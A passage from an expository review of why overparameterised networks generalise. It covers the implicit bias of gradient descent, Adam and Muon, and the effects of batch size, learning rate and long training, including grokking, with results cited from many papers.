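The theorem also doesn't make the starting weights irrelevant. The linear problem has exactly one stationary point, so all runs must end up in the same direction, but a network can have many, and the theorem allows different starting weights to lead to different ones. This is consistent with the experiments in which two perfect fits of the same labels had very different test accuracies. The theorem doesn't cover the ResNets in those experiments anyway, because they have skip connections, and Vardi describes the implicit bias of such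 networks as poorly understood.

The margin also improves slowly in a network. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$.

Which functions have short weight vectors depends on the architecture. In a two-layer "diagonal" linear network, each input number $x_j$ is multiplied by a weight $u_j$ and then by a weight $v_j$, so the network computes a linear function with weights $w_j=u_jv_j$. For a given $w_j$, the smallest possible value of $u_j^2+v_j^2$ is $2|w_j|$. Minimising the squared length of the network's weight vector is therefore the same as minimising the sum of the absolute values $|w_j|$, which tends to set many of the $w_j$ to zero. Training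 the $w_j$ directly instead minimises the sum of their squares, which usually leaves all of them nonzero. Gradient descent therefore favours different functions in the two models, even though both can represent exactly the same ones.

Vardi reports that fully connected linear networks of any depth keep the ordinary maximum-margin preference, provided the training loss goes to zero. Convolutional linear networks favour functions that use few frequencies of the input. For diagonal networks, the preference also depends on the size of the starting weights if training stops at a realistic point, such as a fixed small loss of $10^{-10}$. If the starting weights are large, the network then has the same preference as an ordinary linear model instead of favouring few non-zero weights.

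### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation is a test case for the squared loss in networks of more than one layer. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, a table of numbers. The model is a product of two matrices, $W=W_2W_1$, and gradient descent trains both factors to match the known entries. The factors are full-sized, so their product can be any matrix, and every way of filling in the missing entries is a perfect fit.

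There are at least two natural ideas of a simple matrix. The rank is the number of independent rows. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. They can disagree about the missing entry in

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}$$

With a 4, the rows are multiples of each other, so the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is 5. With a 1, the rank is 2, but the nuclear norm is 4, the smallest possible.

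Vardi reports that Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from very small starting weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for the special case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. Later work refuted the general conjecture and gave theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow from infinitely small starting weights acts like a greedy search for low rank, which first tries to fit the data with a rank-1 matrix and raises the rank only when necessary.

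This preference may not correspond to minimising any norm, because the weights can grow without limit during training. For example, suppose that $z$ is unknown in the matrix with rows $(z,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The matrix has rank 2 for every $z$, but the product of its singular values is always 1. As $z$ grows, one singular value therefore shrinks towards zero, and the matrix gets closer to rank 1 in relative terms. Minimising any reasonable norm would instead keep $z$ small.

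Nobody has shown that low rank plays the same role in practical networks. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow with the squared loss doesn't minimise the rank of the weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks on small datasets. Deeper networks trained with weight decay or the logistic loss do have some tendency towards low rank.

### Adam and Muon prefer other margins

At each step, gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean step length. Other ways of measuring step size give other directions. If the limit is on the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is called sign descent. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that, for linear classifiers trained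 with cross-entropy, each such method maximises the margin relative to the norm used to measure its steps. Sign descent therefore favours classifiers with a large margin relative to the size of their largest weight.

The following table compares perfect fits of one training point, $(2,1)$ with label $+1$, under three measures. Each row gives the fit with the smallest value of one measure among those with a score of exactly 1.

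| Measure to minimise | Preferred by | Weights | Class of $(-1,3)$ | Class of $(-2,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | Gradient descent on a two-layer diagonal network | $(0.5,\,0)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Euclidean length | Gradient descent on a linear model | $(0.4,\,0.2)$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| Largest absolute weight | Sign descent on a linear model | $(0.33,\,0.33)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |

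Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, resembles sign descent. It changes each weight by the learning rate times

$$\frac{p_j}{\sqrt{q_j}+\epsilon}$$

where $p_j$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $q_j$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without $\epsilon$, large and small gradients lead to steps of similar size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam then reaches the maximum margin relative to the largest weight, if there are two classes and each step uses the whole training set. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis extended this to any number of classes.

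Real implementations of Adam include $\epsilon$ in the denominator of each step, with a default of $10^{-8}$ in the software library PyTorch, and this changes which solution Adam approaches in the limit. The gradients shrink as the training loss falls. Once they are far below $\epsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant, so Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient and Adam eventually approaches the ordinary Euclidean maximum-margin solution.

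Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but the time the classifier takes to get close to the Euclidean solution grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. So reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ means the steps take about four times as long to change, while the classifier's time is multiplied by some power of 10,000. The classifier takes longer because the weight vector is already long when the steps change, and the steps are then too small to turn it quickly.

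Their experiments show the same delay. On synthetic data with $\epsilon=10^{-11}$, Adam's steps differed from scaled gradient steps by only about 6 percent, but the classifier's margin had moved only 17 percent of the way from the sign-descent value to the Euclidean one. They also trained small ReLU networks to tell handwritten 3s from 6s, using 100 training images and 100,000 updates. The networks typically reached 100 percent training accuracy within eight updates. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the steps were gradient-like after about 3,000 updates, but the margin did not get even halfway from the sign-descent value to the gradient-descent value in any of eight runs. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, it got that far in three of eight runs. The theory without $\epsilon$ may therefore better predict the results of runs of ordinary length, although it is wrong about the limit.

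Batch size can also change which perfect fit Adam approaches. Gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin solution whether it uses small batches or the whole dataset at each step. But *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on some specially structured datasets, Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin when it processes one example at a time and the largest-weight margin when it uses the whole dataset at each step. On random Gaussian data, Adam also ended up closer to the Euclidean solution when it processed one example at a time than when it used the whole dataset.

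Muon, a newer optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors and sets its non-zero singular values to 1. Among steps with the same spectral norm (largest singular value), this one lowers the loss fastest. For linear classifiers, training this way leads to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the spectral norm of its weights.

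Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that the weights in the practical version of Muon instead converge to the same direction as in gradient descent. This direction has the maximum margin relative to the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of all the entries in a matrix. Computing singular values is slow, so practical Muon divides the gradient by its length plus $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. When the gradient is far smaller than $\epsilon$, the singular values going into the polynomial are close to zero, where the polynomial is almost a straight line. The five rounds therefore multiply every singular value by nearly the same factor, about 485, and the result is almost a plain gradient step. The remaining errors add up to a finite total, so Muon's weights stay within a fixed distance of those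 of a gradient descent run. Both sets of weights grow without limit, so they end up pointing in the same direction.

Their simplest example has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. As in the table, the Frobenius solution has diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2, and the spectral solution has 1/3 for both. With $\epsilon$ removed and five rounds of the usual polynomial, the first entry ends up between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, so the result matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a different polynomial, the spectral preference returns if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the training time.

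With the default settings, Muon's steps become gradient-like only when gradients fall well below $2\times10^{-10}$, so in practice Muon isn't just gradient descent. For the logistic loss and training inputs of length 1, the theorem also requires a learning rate below one billionth. Simulations with the exponential loss and far larger steps drifted the same way, so the effect isn't limited to tiny learning rates, but they ran for 500,000 updates on a toy problem. Like most results on Adam, the theorem covers only linear classifiers. Wu and colleagues cite work by Gronich and Vardi (2026) that extends the ideal version's preference to smooth homogeneous networks, again in terms of stationary points.

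### Does the preferred fit generalise?

For linear classifiers, gradient descent finds the largest margin available, which can help explain good test accuracy. Standard theorems guarantee a low test error if the margin is large compared with the size of the inputs and there are enough training examples. If even the largest margin is small, the guarantee is weak. Similar theorems exist for deep networks, but Vardi notes that they may require far more training examples than people use in practice.

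No preference can be right for all data. If the true class in the table's example depends only on the sign of the first input number, the diagonal network's solution $(0.5,0)$ is correct everywhere, and the other two solutions misclassify $(-1,3)$. If the true class depends on the sign of the sum of the two numbers, sign descent's solution is correct everywhere, and the other two misclassify $(-2,3)$. The training point fits both rules. Measuring one input in centimetres instead of metres also changes which fit has the shortest weight vector. Fan and Szepesvári therefore expect Adam's late turn towards the Euclidean margin to raise test accuracy on some datasets and lower it on others.

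Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic problem in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* They consider stochastic convex optimisation, in which every example contributes a convex loss, so any local minimum is also a global one. After one pass over $T$ examples with a suitable learning rate, SGD's expected loss on new data provably exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. If implicit bias explained this generalisation, SGD should keep some measure of simplicity, called a regulariser, low while it fits the data.

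They begin with a smooth convex loss for which gradient descent misses the nearest minimum. The loss is zero on the half-line of points $(\alpha,1)$ with $\alpha\ge0$. Elsewhere it is half the squared distance to that half-line, but with distance measured by

$$\lVert u\rVert_\Sigma^2=u_1^2+u_1u_2+u_2^2$$

instead of in the Euclidean way. Starting from $(0,0)$, the nearest minimum is $(0,1)$. The gradient there is $(-0.5,-1)$, so the weights move to the right as well as up. Later they move straight up, and nothing brings them back to the left. With very small steps they end at about $(0.19,1)$. The result for linear models doesn't apply because this loss isn't the squared error of a linear model.

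A second loss has the same minima near $(0,1)$ and $(0.19,1)$ but uses ordinary distance, so gradient descent ends at $(0,1)$. If one regulariser explained both outcomes, the two points would have to be equally simple by its measure. With a strongly convex regulariser, such as the squared length of the weight vector or its squared distance from some other point, the points between them would then be even simpler, and those points fit equally well. Dauber and colleagues extended the argument by showing that, for essentially every regulariser, there is a problem on which SGD ends at a solution that is worse by that measure than another solution with the same or lower training loss.

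Because the right regulariser may depend on the data, Dauber and colleagues also allow a different regulariser for each data distribution. They construct a distribution on which SGD generalises but where, for any regulariser, a very large set of solutions does at least as well as SGD's on both training loss and the regulariser. The set is so large that, on some other convex problem, a solution from it could fit the training data perfectly and still do badly on new data. So knowing that SGD's solution is in this set is not enough to conclude that it generalises. The construction needs the number of weights to be at least of the order of the number of examples, as it is in overparameterised models.

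The result rules out a universal explanation, but not a more specific one. The authors acknowledge that, for a particular problem, every solution in the set might generalise. They also constructed their problems to prove the result, and these don't resemble image classification, where a preference for large margins could still explain much of the generalisation. In the constructed problems, SGD is stable when one training example is replaced, and this stability could explain generalisation where a regulariser can't.

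The difficulty also arises in very small neural networks. Vardi describes a result about a single ReLU unit trained from zero by gradient flow on the squared loss. If a function of the weights is always smallest, among all perfect fits, at the one that training finds, then it must be constant everywhere except at zero, so it can't distinguish between fits. But if the unit's activation function is strictly increasing, training ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, as in a linear model.

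The exact bias of a ReLU unit has no such description, but an approximate one exists: the final weight vector is at most twice as long as that of the shortest perfect fit. An error bound proportional to the length of the weights is therefore at most twice as large as it would be for the shortest fit. If the training inputs are all perpendicular to each other and the starting weights meet certain conditions, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network finds a perfect fit with the shortest possible weight vector.

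Larger networks may not keep their weights small. Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization*, point to experiments in which the weights moved far from both zero and their starting values, and farther with more training examples. They propose instead that the shape of the loss surface confines SGD to small regions around good minima. Their proof assumes Gaussian noise in the gradients and a form of convexity near those minima. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, argue that good generalisation may come mainly from the model itself, so even a perfect fit picked at random could do well on new data.

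## How do training settings and training time change the result?

Among networks that fit CIFAR-10's training images, those trained with very large batches typically have test accuracy about two percentage points lower than those trained with small batches. The learning rate may matter more, but few experiments compare learning rates among networks that fit the training data equally well. Continuing to train after reaching 100 percent training accuracy usually changes little. On small arithmetic problems, though, test accuracy can rise from chance to nearly perfect hundreds of thousands of steps after the network fits the training data.

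A setting that only slows training can appear to cause a worse fit, so a fair comparison requires every run to have fitted the training set. Several well-known studies include runs that had not fitted it, or don't report the training accuracies needed to check.

### Batch size

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and photographs. They used Adam with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and ran each one until the loss stopped improving. Test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with large batches on all six networks. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest comparison, because it reached 99.99 percent training accuracy with both batch sizes. Its test accuracy was 89.24 percent with small batches and 87.26 percent with large ones.

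Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise in small-batch gradients. They argued that this noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss surface, so training ends in a wide one, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this. Stopping the large-batch runs earlier wouldn't have helped, because their test accuracy didn't peak and then fall.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected the number of updates instead. Researchers usually give both batch sizes the same number of epochs, so a run with batches of 4,096 makes only 1/32 as many updates as a run with batches of 128. The random part of each update also shrinks. Its variance is proportional to $\eta^2/M$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ the batch size, so keeping it constant means raising the learning rate in proportion to $\sqrt M$. Hoffer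 and colleagues made three changes to large-batch training, one after another. For a ResNet44 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.83 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 86.10 |
| Learning rate also raised by $\sqrt{32}$ | 89.30 |
| Batch normalisation also computed over groups of 128 | 90.50 |
| 32 times as many epochs as well | 93.07 |

With all three changes, large batches beat small ones on five of six networks and came within 0.13 points on the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches do worse because training makes too few updates, not because of the batch size itself. Their ResNet44 results only partly support this, since the first two changes recovered 4.4 points of the 6.7-point deficit without any extra updates. They also don't list final training accuracies, so part of the original deficit may come from runs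 that hadn't finished fitting the training data. Incomplete fitting is less likely to explain the deficit in Keskar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had fitted almost every training image.

A batch of 4,096 is still a random sample. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, got rid of the sampling and computed every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a ResNet-18 with weight decay and data augmentation throughout:

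| Training | Updates | Training loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85 |
| Clipping, gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68 |

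The full-batch run in the second row had not fitted the training set, though people often have this kind of result in mind when they say that full-batch training generalises badly. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, brought the training loss down to SGD's level. Geiping and colleagues give losses here rather than training accuracies, but the losses put a limit on the training error. Every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$, so an average loss of 0.0017 means that at most 0.25 percent of the training images are misclassified.

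At this equal fit, full-batch training was still 1.85 points behind. The gradient penalty closed the gap. It splits the training set into $K$ fixed blocks and minimises

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\nabla L_k(w)\rVert^2$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on block $k$. Earlier mathematical work had found that SGD with a finite learning rate behaves roughly as if its loss contained this extra term. Full-batch gradient descent has a similar hidden term, but with only the gradient of the whole training set in it. Suppose there are two blocks and one weight, and the gradients of the blocks are $3$ and $-3$. The whole gradient is zero, so full-batch training has no reason to leave, while the average squared gradient over the blocks is 9. The penalty favours weights at which each block separately is close to a minimum.

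Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 percent, which is less than the variation between runs. This is expected if SGD already has this preference. Geiping and colleagues also removed the remaining randomness by replacing random augmentation with a fixed set of ten altered versions of the training set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 percent accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20 percent.

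Random batches are not necessary for good generalisation. But the best full-batch run used blocks of 32 images, and it succeeded by adding a penalty that copies an effect of small batches. The result does not show that batch size makes no difference without that penalty.

Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested the effect of batch size in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or dropout. All SGD runs reached 100 percent training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.52 percent with batches of 32 to 84.72 with 128, 84.28 with 512 and 83.27 with 2,048. The total drop of 2.25 points is much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.26 points for the smallest batches and 0.39 for the largest.

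Hoffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because every run lasted 80 epochs, which is about 125,000 updates with batches of 32 but only 2,000 with batches of 2,048. Johannsen raised the learning rate along with the batch size, which probably compensates for some of the missing updates but not all. The absolute accuracies also call for some caution, because in another of Johannsen's experiments a network of the same size fitted the same 50,000 images perfectly but reached only 65.8 percent test accuracy. Something other than batch size therefore changed test accuracy by about 20 points.

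With only one update per epoch, Johannsen's full-batch run had barely started to learn. It reached 36.7 percent training accuracy on a subset of only 5,000 images. Its test accuracy of 32.71 percent is therefore not good evidence for Johannsen's claim that SGD's noise is critical.

Excluding runs that did not fit the training data, the studies report similar drops in test accuracy when going from small to very large batches: 2.0 points in Keskar and colleagues' cleanest case, 1.85 in Geiping and colleagues' run with gradient clipping, and 2.25 in Johannsen's. Longer training, higher learning rates or an explicit penalty can recover most or all of that loss.

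### Learning rate

Most training runs start with a large learning rate and reduce it later. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) compared starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The run that started at 0.01 was ahead on both training and validation images for the first 60 epochs. When both rates dropped, the run that started at 0.1 overtook it on validation images and stayed ahead.

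Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which a network learns different patterns. They build a dataset with a noisy pattern and a memorable one. A linear classifier can fit the noisy pattern, but needs many examples to learn it reliably. The memorable pattern hardly varies, so it can be learned from a few examples, but only by a nonlinear classifier. A fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth only the memorable one, and the rest contain both.

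Li and colleagues studied a two-layer network trained on examples that contain a memorable pattern, a noisy pattern, or both. They proved that the network does worse on new data when trained with a small learning rate than when trained with a large rate that is later lowered, even though the small-rate network reaches a training loss at least as low. With a small rate, the network learns the memorable pattern almost at once. It then classifies the 80 percent of examples with that pattern correctly and confidently, so their gradients nearly vanish and it has only the remaining 20 percent from which to learn the noisy pattern. With a large rate, noise in the updates keeps the network from fitting the memorable pattern at first, so it learns the noisy pattern from all the examples that have it, which are 80 percent of the total. It learns the memorable pattern after the rate drops.

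Li and colleagues also tried this on photographs, by adding an easily memorized patch of 7 by 7 pixels to CIFAR-10. About 64 percent of the training images had the patch added to the photograph, 16 percent had only the patch, and 20 percent were unchanged. The network with the small learning rate learned the patch quickly, and its accuracy on clean photographs was 70 percent, compared with about 83 percent when it trained on the original dataset. The network with the large learning rate did not learn the patch until its rate dropped. In a separate experiment without patches, adding noise inside the small-rate network and reducing it over time raised validation accuracy by 4.72 points. The paper shows training accuracy only as curves, so these results don't strictly compare networks with perfect training accuracy.

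Large steps also limit where training can settle. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ (the second derivative of the loss), each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows. Training with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200.

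A network's weights don't necessarily diverge when the learning rate is too high for gradient descent to settle at a minimum. For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac14(1-\theta^2)^2$ has a minimum at $\theta=1$ with curvature 2, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 1. With a rate of 1.1, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116, and the loss between 0.028 and 0.015, for as long as training continues. If the rate then drops to 0.5, the weight goes to 1 and the loss to zero.

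Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that a network makes hidden progress while its loss is stuck like this. The noise in SGD's updates grows with the training loss and would disappear if the network fitted every example. Large steps keep the loss high, which sustains the noise. In the two-layer diagonal networks, where each input has the weight $u_jv_j$, the noise in each factor is proportional to the other factor. This kind of noise tends to shrink the factors. For comparison, multiplying a number by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves three quarters of it, although the average multiplier is 1. The gradient restores the weights that the network needs to fit the data, and the others decay towards zero. When the learning rate finally drops, the network fits the data with few active features.

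Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a test error of 12 or 35 percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 35 percent with large steps and 60 percent with small ones. In one of the DenseNet's last layers, 10 to 20 percent of the features were distinct and active after training with large steps, compared with 50 to 60 percent after training with small ones. The researchers leave open whether the sparser features cause the better accuracy on real images. If the steps are too large, the network never fits all of its training points.

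They report equal training loss only for a much smaller experiment, in which a three-layer network learned to imitate a smaller one from 50 examples. All runs reached a loss of 0.001, and those that spent longer at a large learning rate had a lower test loss. So the effect exists when runs fit the training data equally well, but its size on photographs is less certain. Incomplete fitting probably doesn't explain the whole 23-point difference on CIFAR-10, since ResNet-18s usually fit those images without trouble. When Geiping and colleagues trained with SGD and no augmentation, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increased validation accuracy from 84.3 to 90.1 percent, a smaller but still substantial gain. They don't list training losses for these two runs.

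Full-batch gradient descent can spend much of its training near the highest curvature that the learning rate $\eta$ allows. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature often hovers around $2/\eta$, or exceeds it, while the loss keeps falling. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) takes its name from this observation. The low curvature that large learning rates maintain doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite experiments in which full-batch training with large steps found flat solutions that generalised poorly. In their own diagonal networks, large steps without SGD's noise generally didn't lead to the sparsest solution.

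According to the 2026 paper, the weights may move chaotically at practical learning rates, so that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones and training has no single end point to analyse. The paper's bound on the generalisation gap therefore covers the whole set of weights that training keeps moving through, and depends on that set's fractal dimension.

### Optimiser

Johannsen also tested Adam. With batches of 128, it scored 85.47 percent, 0.75 points more than SGD with the same batch size and about the same as SGD with batches of 32. Adam's reported generalisation gap of 14.53 points implies that its training accuracy was also 100 percent. Johannsen tried one learning rate for each combination of optimiser and batch size, so more tuning could easily change the order.

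Earlier experience was usually the opposite. In 2019, Li and colleagues wrote that adaptive methods such as Adam had often generalised worse than SGD, and that modern architectures often did best with SGD and a hand-tuned learning rate. They also mention a toy problem on which Adam provably generalises worse. On an ordinary image benchmark, choosing between well-tuned SGD and Adam may change test accuracy by a point or less when both fit the training data equally well, but the evidence for this is limited to one small network.

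The differences are much larger in a study of small mathematical tasks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to compose permutations of five objects. They hid some of the products during training and tested the network on those. Every variant of Adam they tried reached 100 percent training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 updates, but results on the hidden products after 100,000 updates varied a great deal. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much training data to generalise as with most of the other variants. Noise in the updates or weights also helped. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten.

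Neither study tests Muon or other recent optimisers. Known results on which margins Muon tends to maximise can't replace such tests, because a larger margin of one kind doesn't necessarily mean higher test accuracy.

### One run after it has fitted the training set

Power and colleagues are better known for their results from longer training. One of their tasks was division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number $z$ from 0 to 96 for which $zy$ leaves the same remainder as $x$ when divided by 97. For example, $1/2=49$, because $49\times2=98$ leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. Its inputs represented each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 49 comes after 48.

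Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. At that point, validation accuracy, measured on the other half of the equations, was no better than chance, and it improved very little until about step 100,000. Validation loss got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000. Validation accuracy then climbed and came close to perfect after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

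At step 10,000, the network fit the training data perfectly but was useless on new equations. The final network also fit the training data perfectly, and it had the same architecture, training data and starting weights.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For the permutation task, with 25 to 30 percent of all products in the training set, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to 99 percent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, a network with 25 percent of the products needs five to eight times as many steps as one with 30 percent. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. Longer training doesn't always help. On the operation $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95 percent of the equations.

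Some of the networks that generalised had learned the structure of the problem. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay along a loop, in the order given by repeatedly adding 8. This structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### Why the improvement comes so late

A common explanation is that training favours different solutions early and late. Lyu and colleagues (2024) analysed homogeneous networks trained with weight decay. Early on, the weights barely move relative to their starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. It can fit the training set this way but may generalise badly. Much later, weight decay moves the network towards a fit with smaller weights and new features. Lyu and colleagues proved that the change between the two phases is sharp. But Xu, Vardi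 and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, point out that the proof guarantees only a stationary point in the late phase, as in the margin theorem for homogeneous networks. It therefore doesn't prove that the network ends up generalising.

Xu and colleagues gave a complete proof for a simpler case, linear regression with weight decay. The earlier two-weight linear model illustrates their argument. With the squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, training from $(1,-1)$ on the single point $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ left the new point $(0,1)$ in class $-1$. The weights are the sum of a fitted part $(a,a)$ and a leftover part $(k,-k)$. The leftover part is perpendicular to the training input, so without weight decay $k$ stays at 1.

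Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, so each step also multiplies all weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. (Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, not a curvature.) With $\lambda=0.001$, this factor is 0.9999. The model gets the training point right after the first step, and $a$ is close to its final value of 0.5 after about a dozen. The new point's score, $a-k$, becomes positive only when $k$ drops below 0.5, which takes about 6,900 steps. If the new point's true class is $+1$, the model has then grokked it. With a tenth of the weight decay, the score takes about 69,000 steps to become positive, and without weight decay it never does.

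Xu and colleagues proved the general version for linear models with far more weights than examples, provided that some setting of the weights gives every input its correct value and there are enough examples. The training loss falls quickly, while the test loss stays high for a time before eventually becoming arbitrarily small. A small enough weight decay can make this delay arbitrarily long. In their experiments, two-layer ReLU networks responded similarly to the training settings. They conclude that grokking comes from particular training conditions and that tuning those conditions can prevent it without changing the architecture.

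Xu and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis by Boursier and colleagues, which found a similar pattern for smooth losses in general. Training first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay, then slowly moves towards a fit with smaller weights. Neither analysis by itself explains how a network learns to arrange numbers in a loop for modular addition, since the features in Xu and colleagues' model are fixed from the start.

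Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run on modular division. Other effects can make unneeded parts of the solution fade slowly. With the logistic loss, for example, the fitted part keeps growing slowly and eventually outweighs the leftover part, which is why the same model needed billions of steps to change its prediction starting from $(10,-10)$.

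*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) calculates such delays, with and without weight decay, for a model that has to learn one useful "core" feature among many nuisance features. Whether and when the model groks depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, the regularisation and the number of examples per input dimension. The model can learn the core feature correctly and still have low test accuracy, because what it learned about the nuisance features interferes with its predictions. This effect is strongest when the model is only just large enough to fit its training data. In their review of solvable models, Lavie and colleagues also place the long delays near such critical points.

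Rounding errors can prevent grokking altogether. Without regularisation, the scores can keep growing after a perfect fit until the computer rounds the loss on training examples to exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient then vanishes, so training stops before the network has generalised. This would explain why many networks never grok without weight decay, although Power and colleagues' modular division run is evidence that some can.

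### How common is late improvement?

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. But Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to induce it deliberately, using a theory of how the training and test losses depend on the size of the weights. They could also use the theory to remove grokking from the arithmetic tasks. Xu and colleagues list further cases in image classifiers and large language models. They also cite Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who argue that grokking may appear only in very specific situations.

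None of these studies measures how often grokking happens in ordinary training, and any count would depend on the definition. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the delay runs from the first epoch with 99 percent training accuracy to the first with 98 percent validation accuracy. A model size counts as grokking only if all ten random seeds have a delay, though a delay of one epoch would be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the word only for large delays and warns against applying it to every late rise in a validation curve. It also recommends tracking continuous quantities such as the loss and the margins, because a threshold can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump.

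On standard image benchmarks, training long after a perfect fit seems to have little effect on accuracy. In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, 2,000 extra epochs barely changed the validation error. Geiping and colleagues extended their best full-batch run from 3,000 to 6,000 steps, and its accuracy stayed at 95.68 percent. Power and colleagues write that practitioners are used to small gains in validation accuracy after the validation loss stops falling, but not to a rise from chance to near perfection.

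In image networks, the benefit of training longer at a high learning rate may appear only after the rate is lowered. Hoffer and colleagues kept training at a high rate after the validation error had levelled off, when many practitioners would have lowered the rate. The extra epochs seemed to achieve nothing at first, but the validation error fell sharply once the rate dropped, and the final network was more accurate than it would have been with an earlier drop.

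## Do networks picked at random among the perfect fits generalise?

Networks picked at random from all those that fit a training set perfectly do much better than chance on new data, but usually worse than networks trained by gradient descent. In one experiment with 16 handwritten digits, the random networks averaged 83 percent test accuracy and well-trained networks 96 percent. In some experiments on very narrow networks, the random ones did better, and the reason is still unclear.

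If nearly all perfect fits generalised well, almost any method of fitting the data would work, and the bias of gradient descent towards particular fits would matter little. If fits that generalise well are rare, training must be favouring them.

### The volume hypothesis

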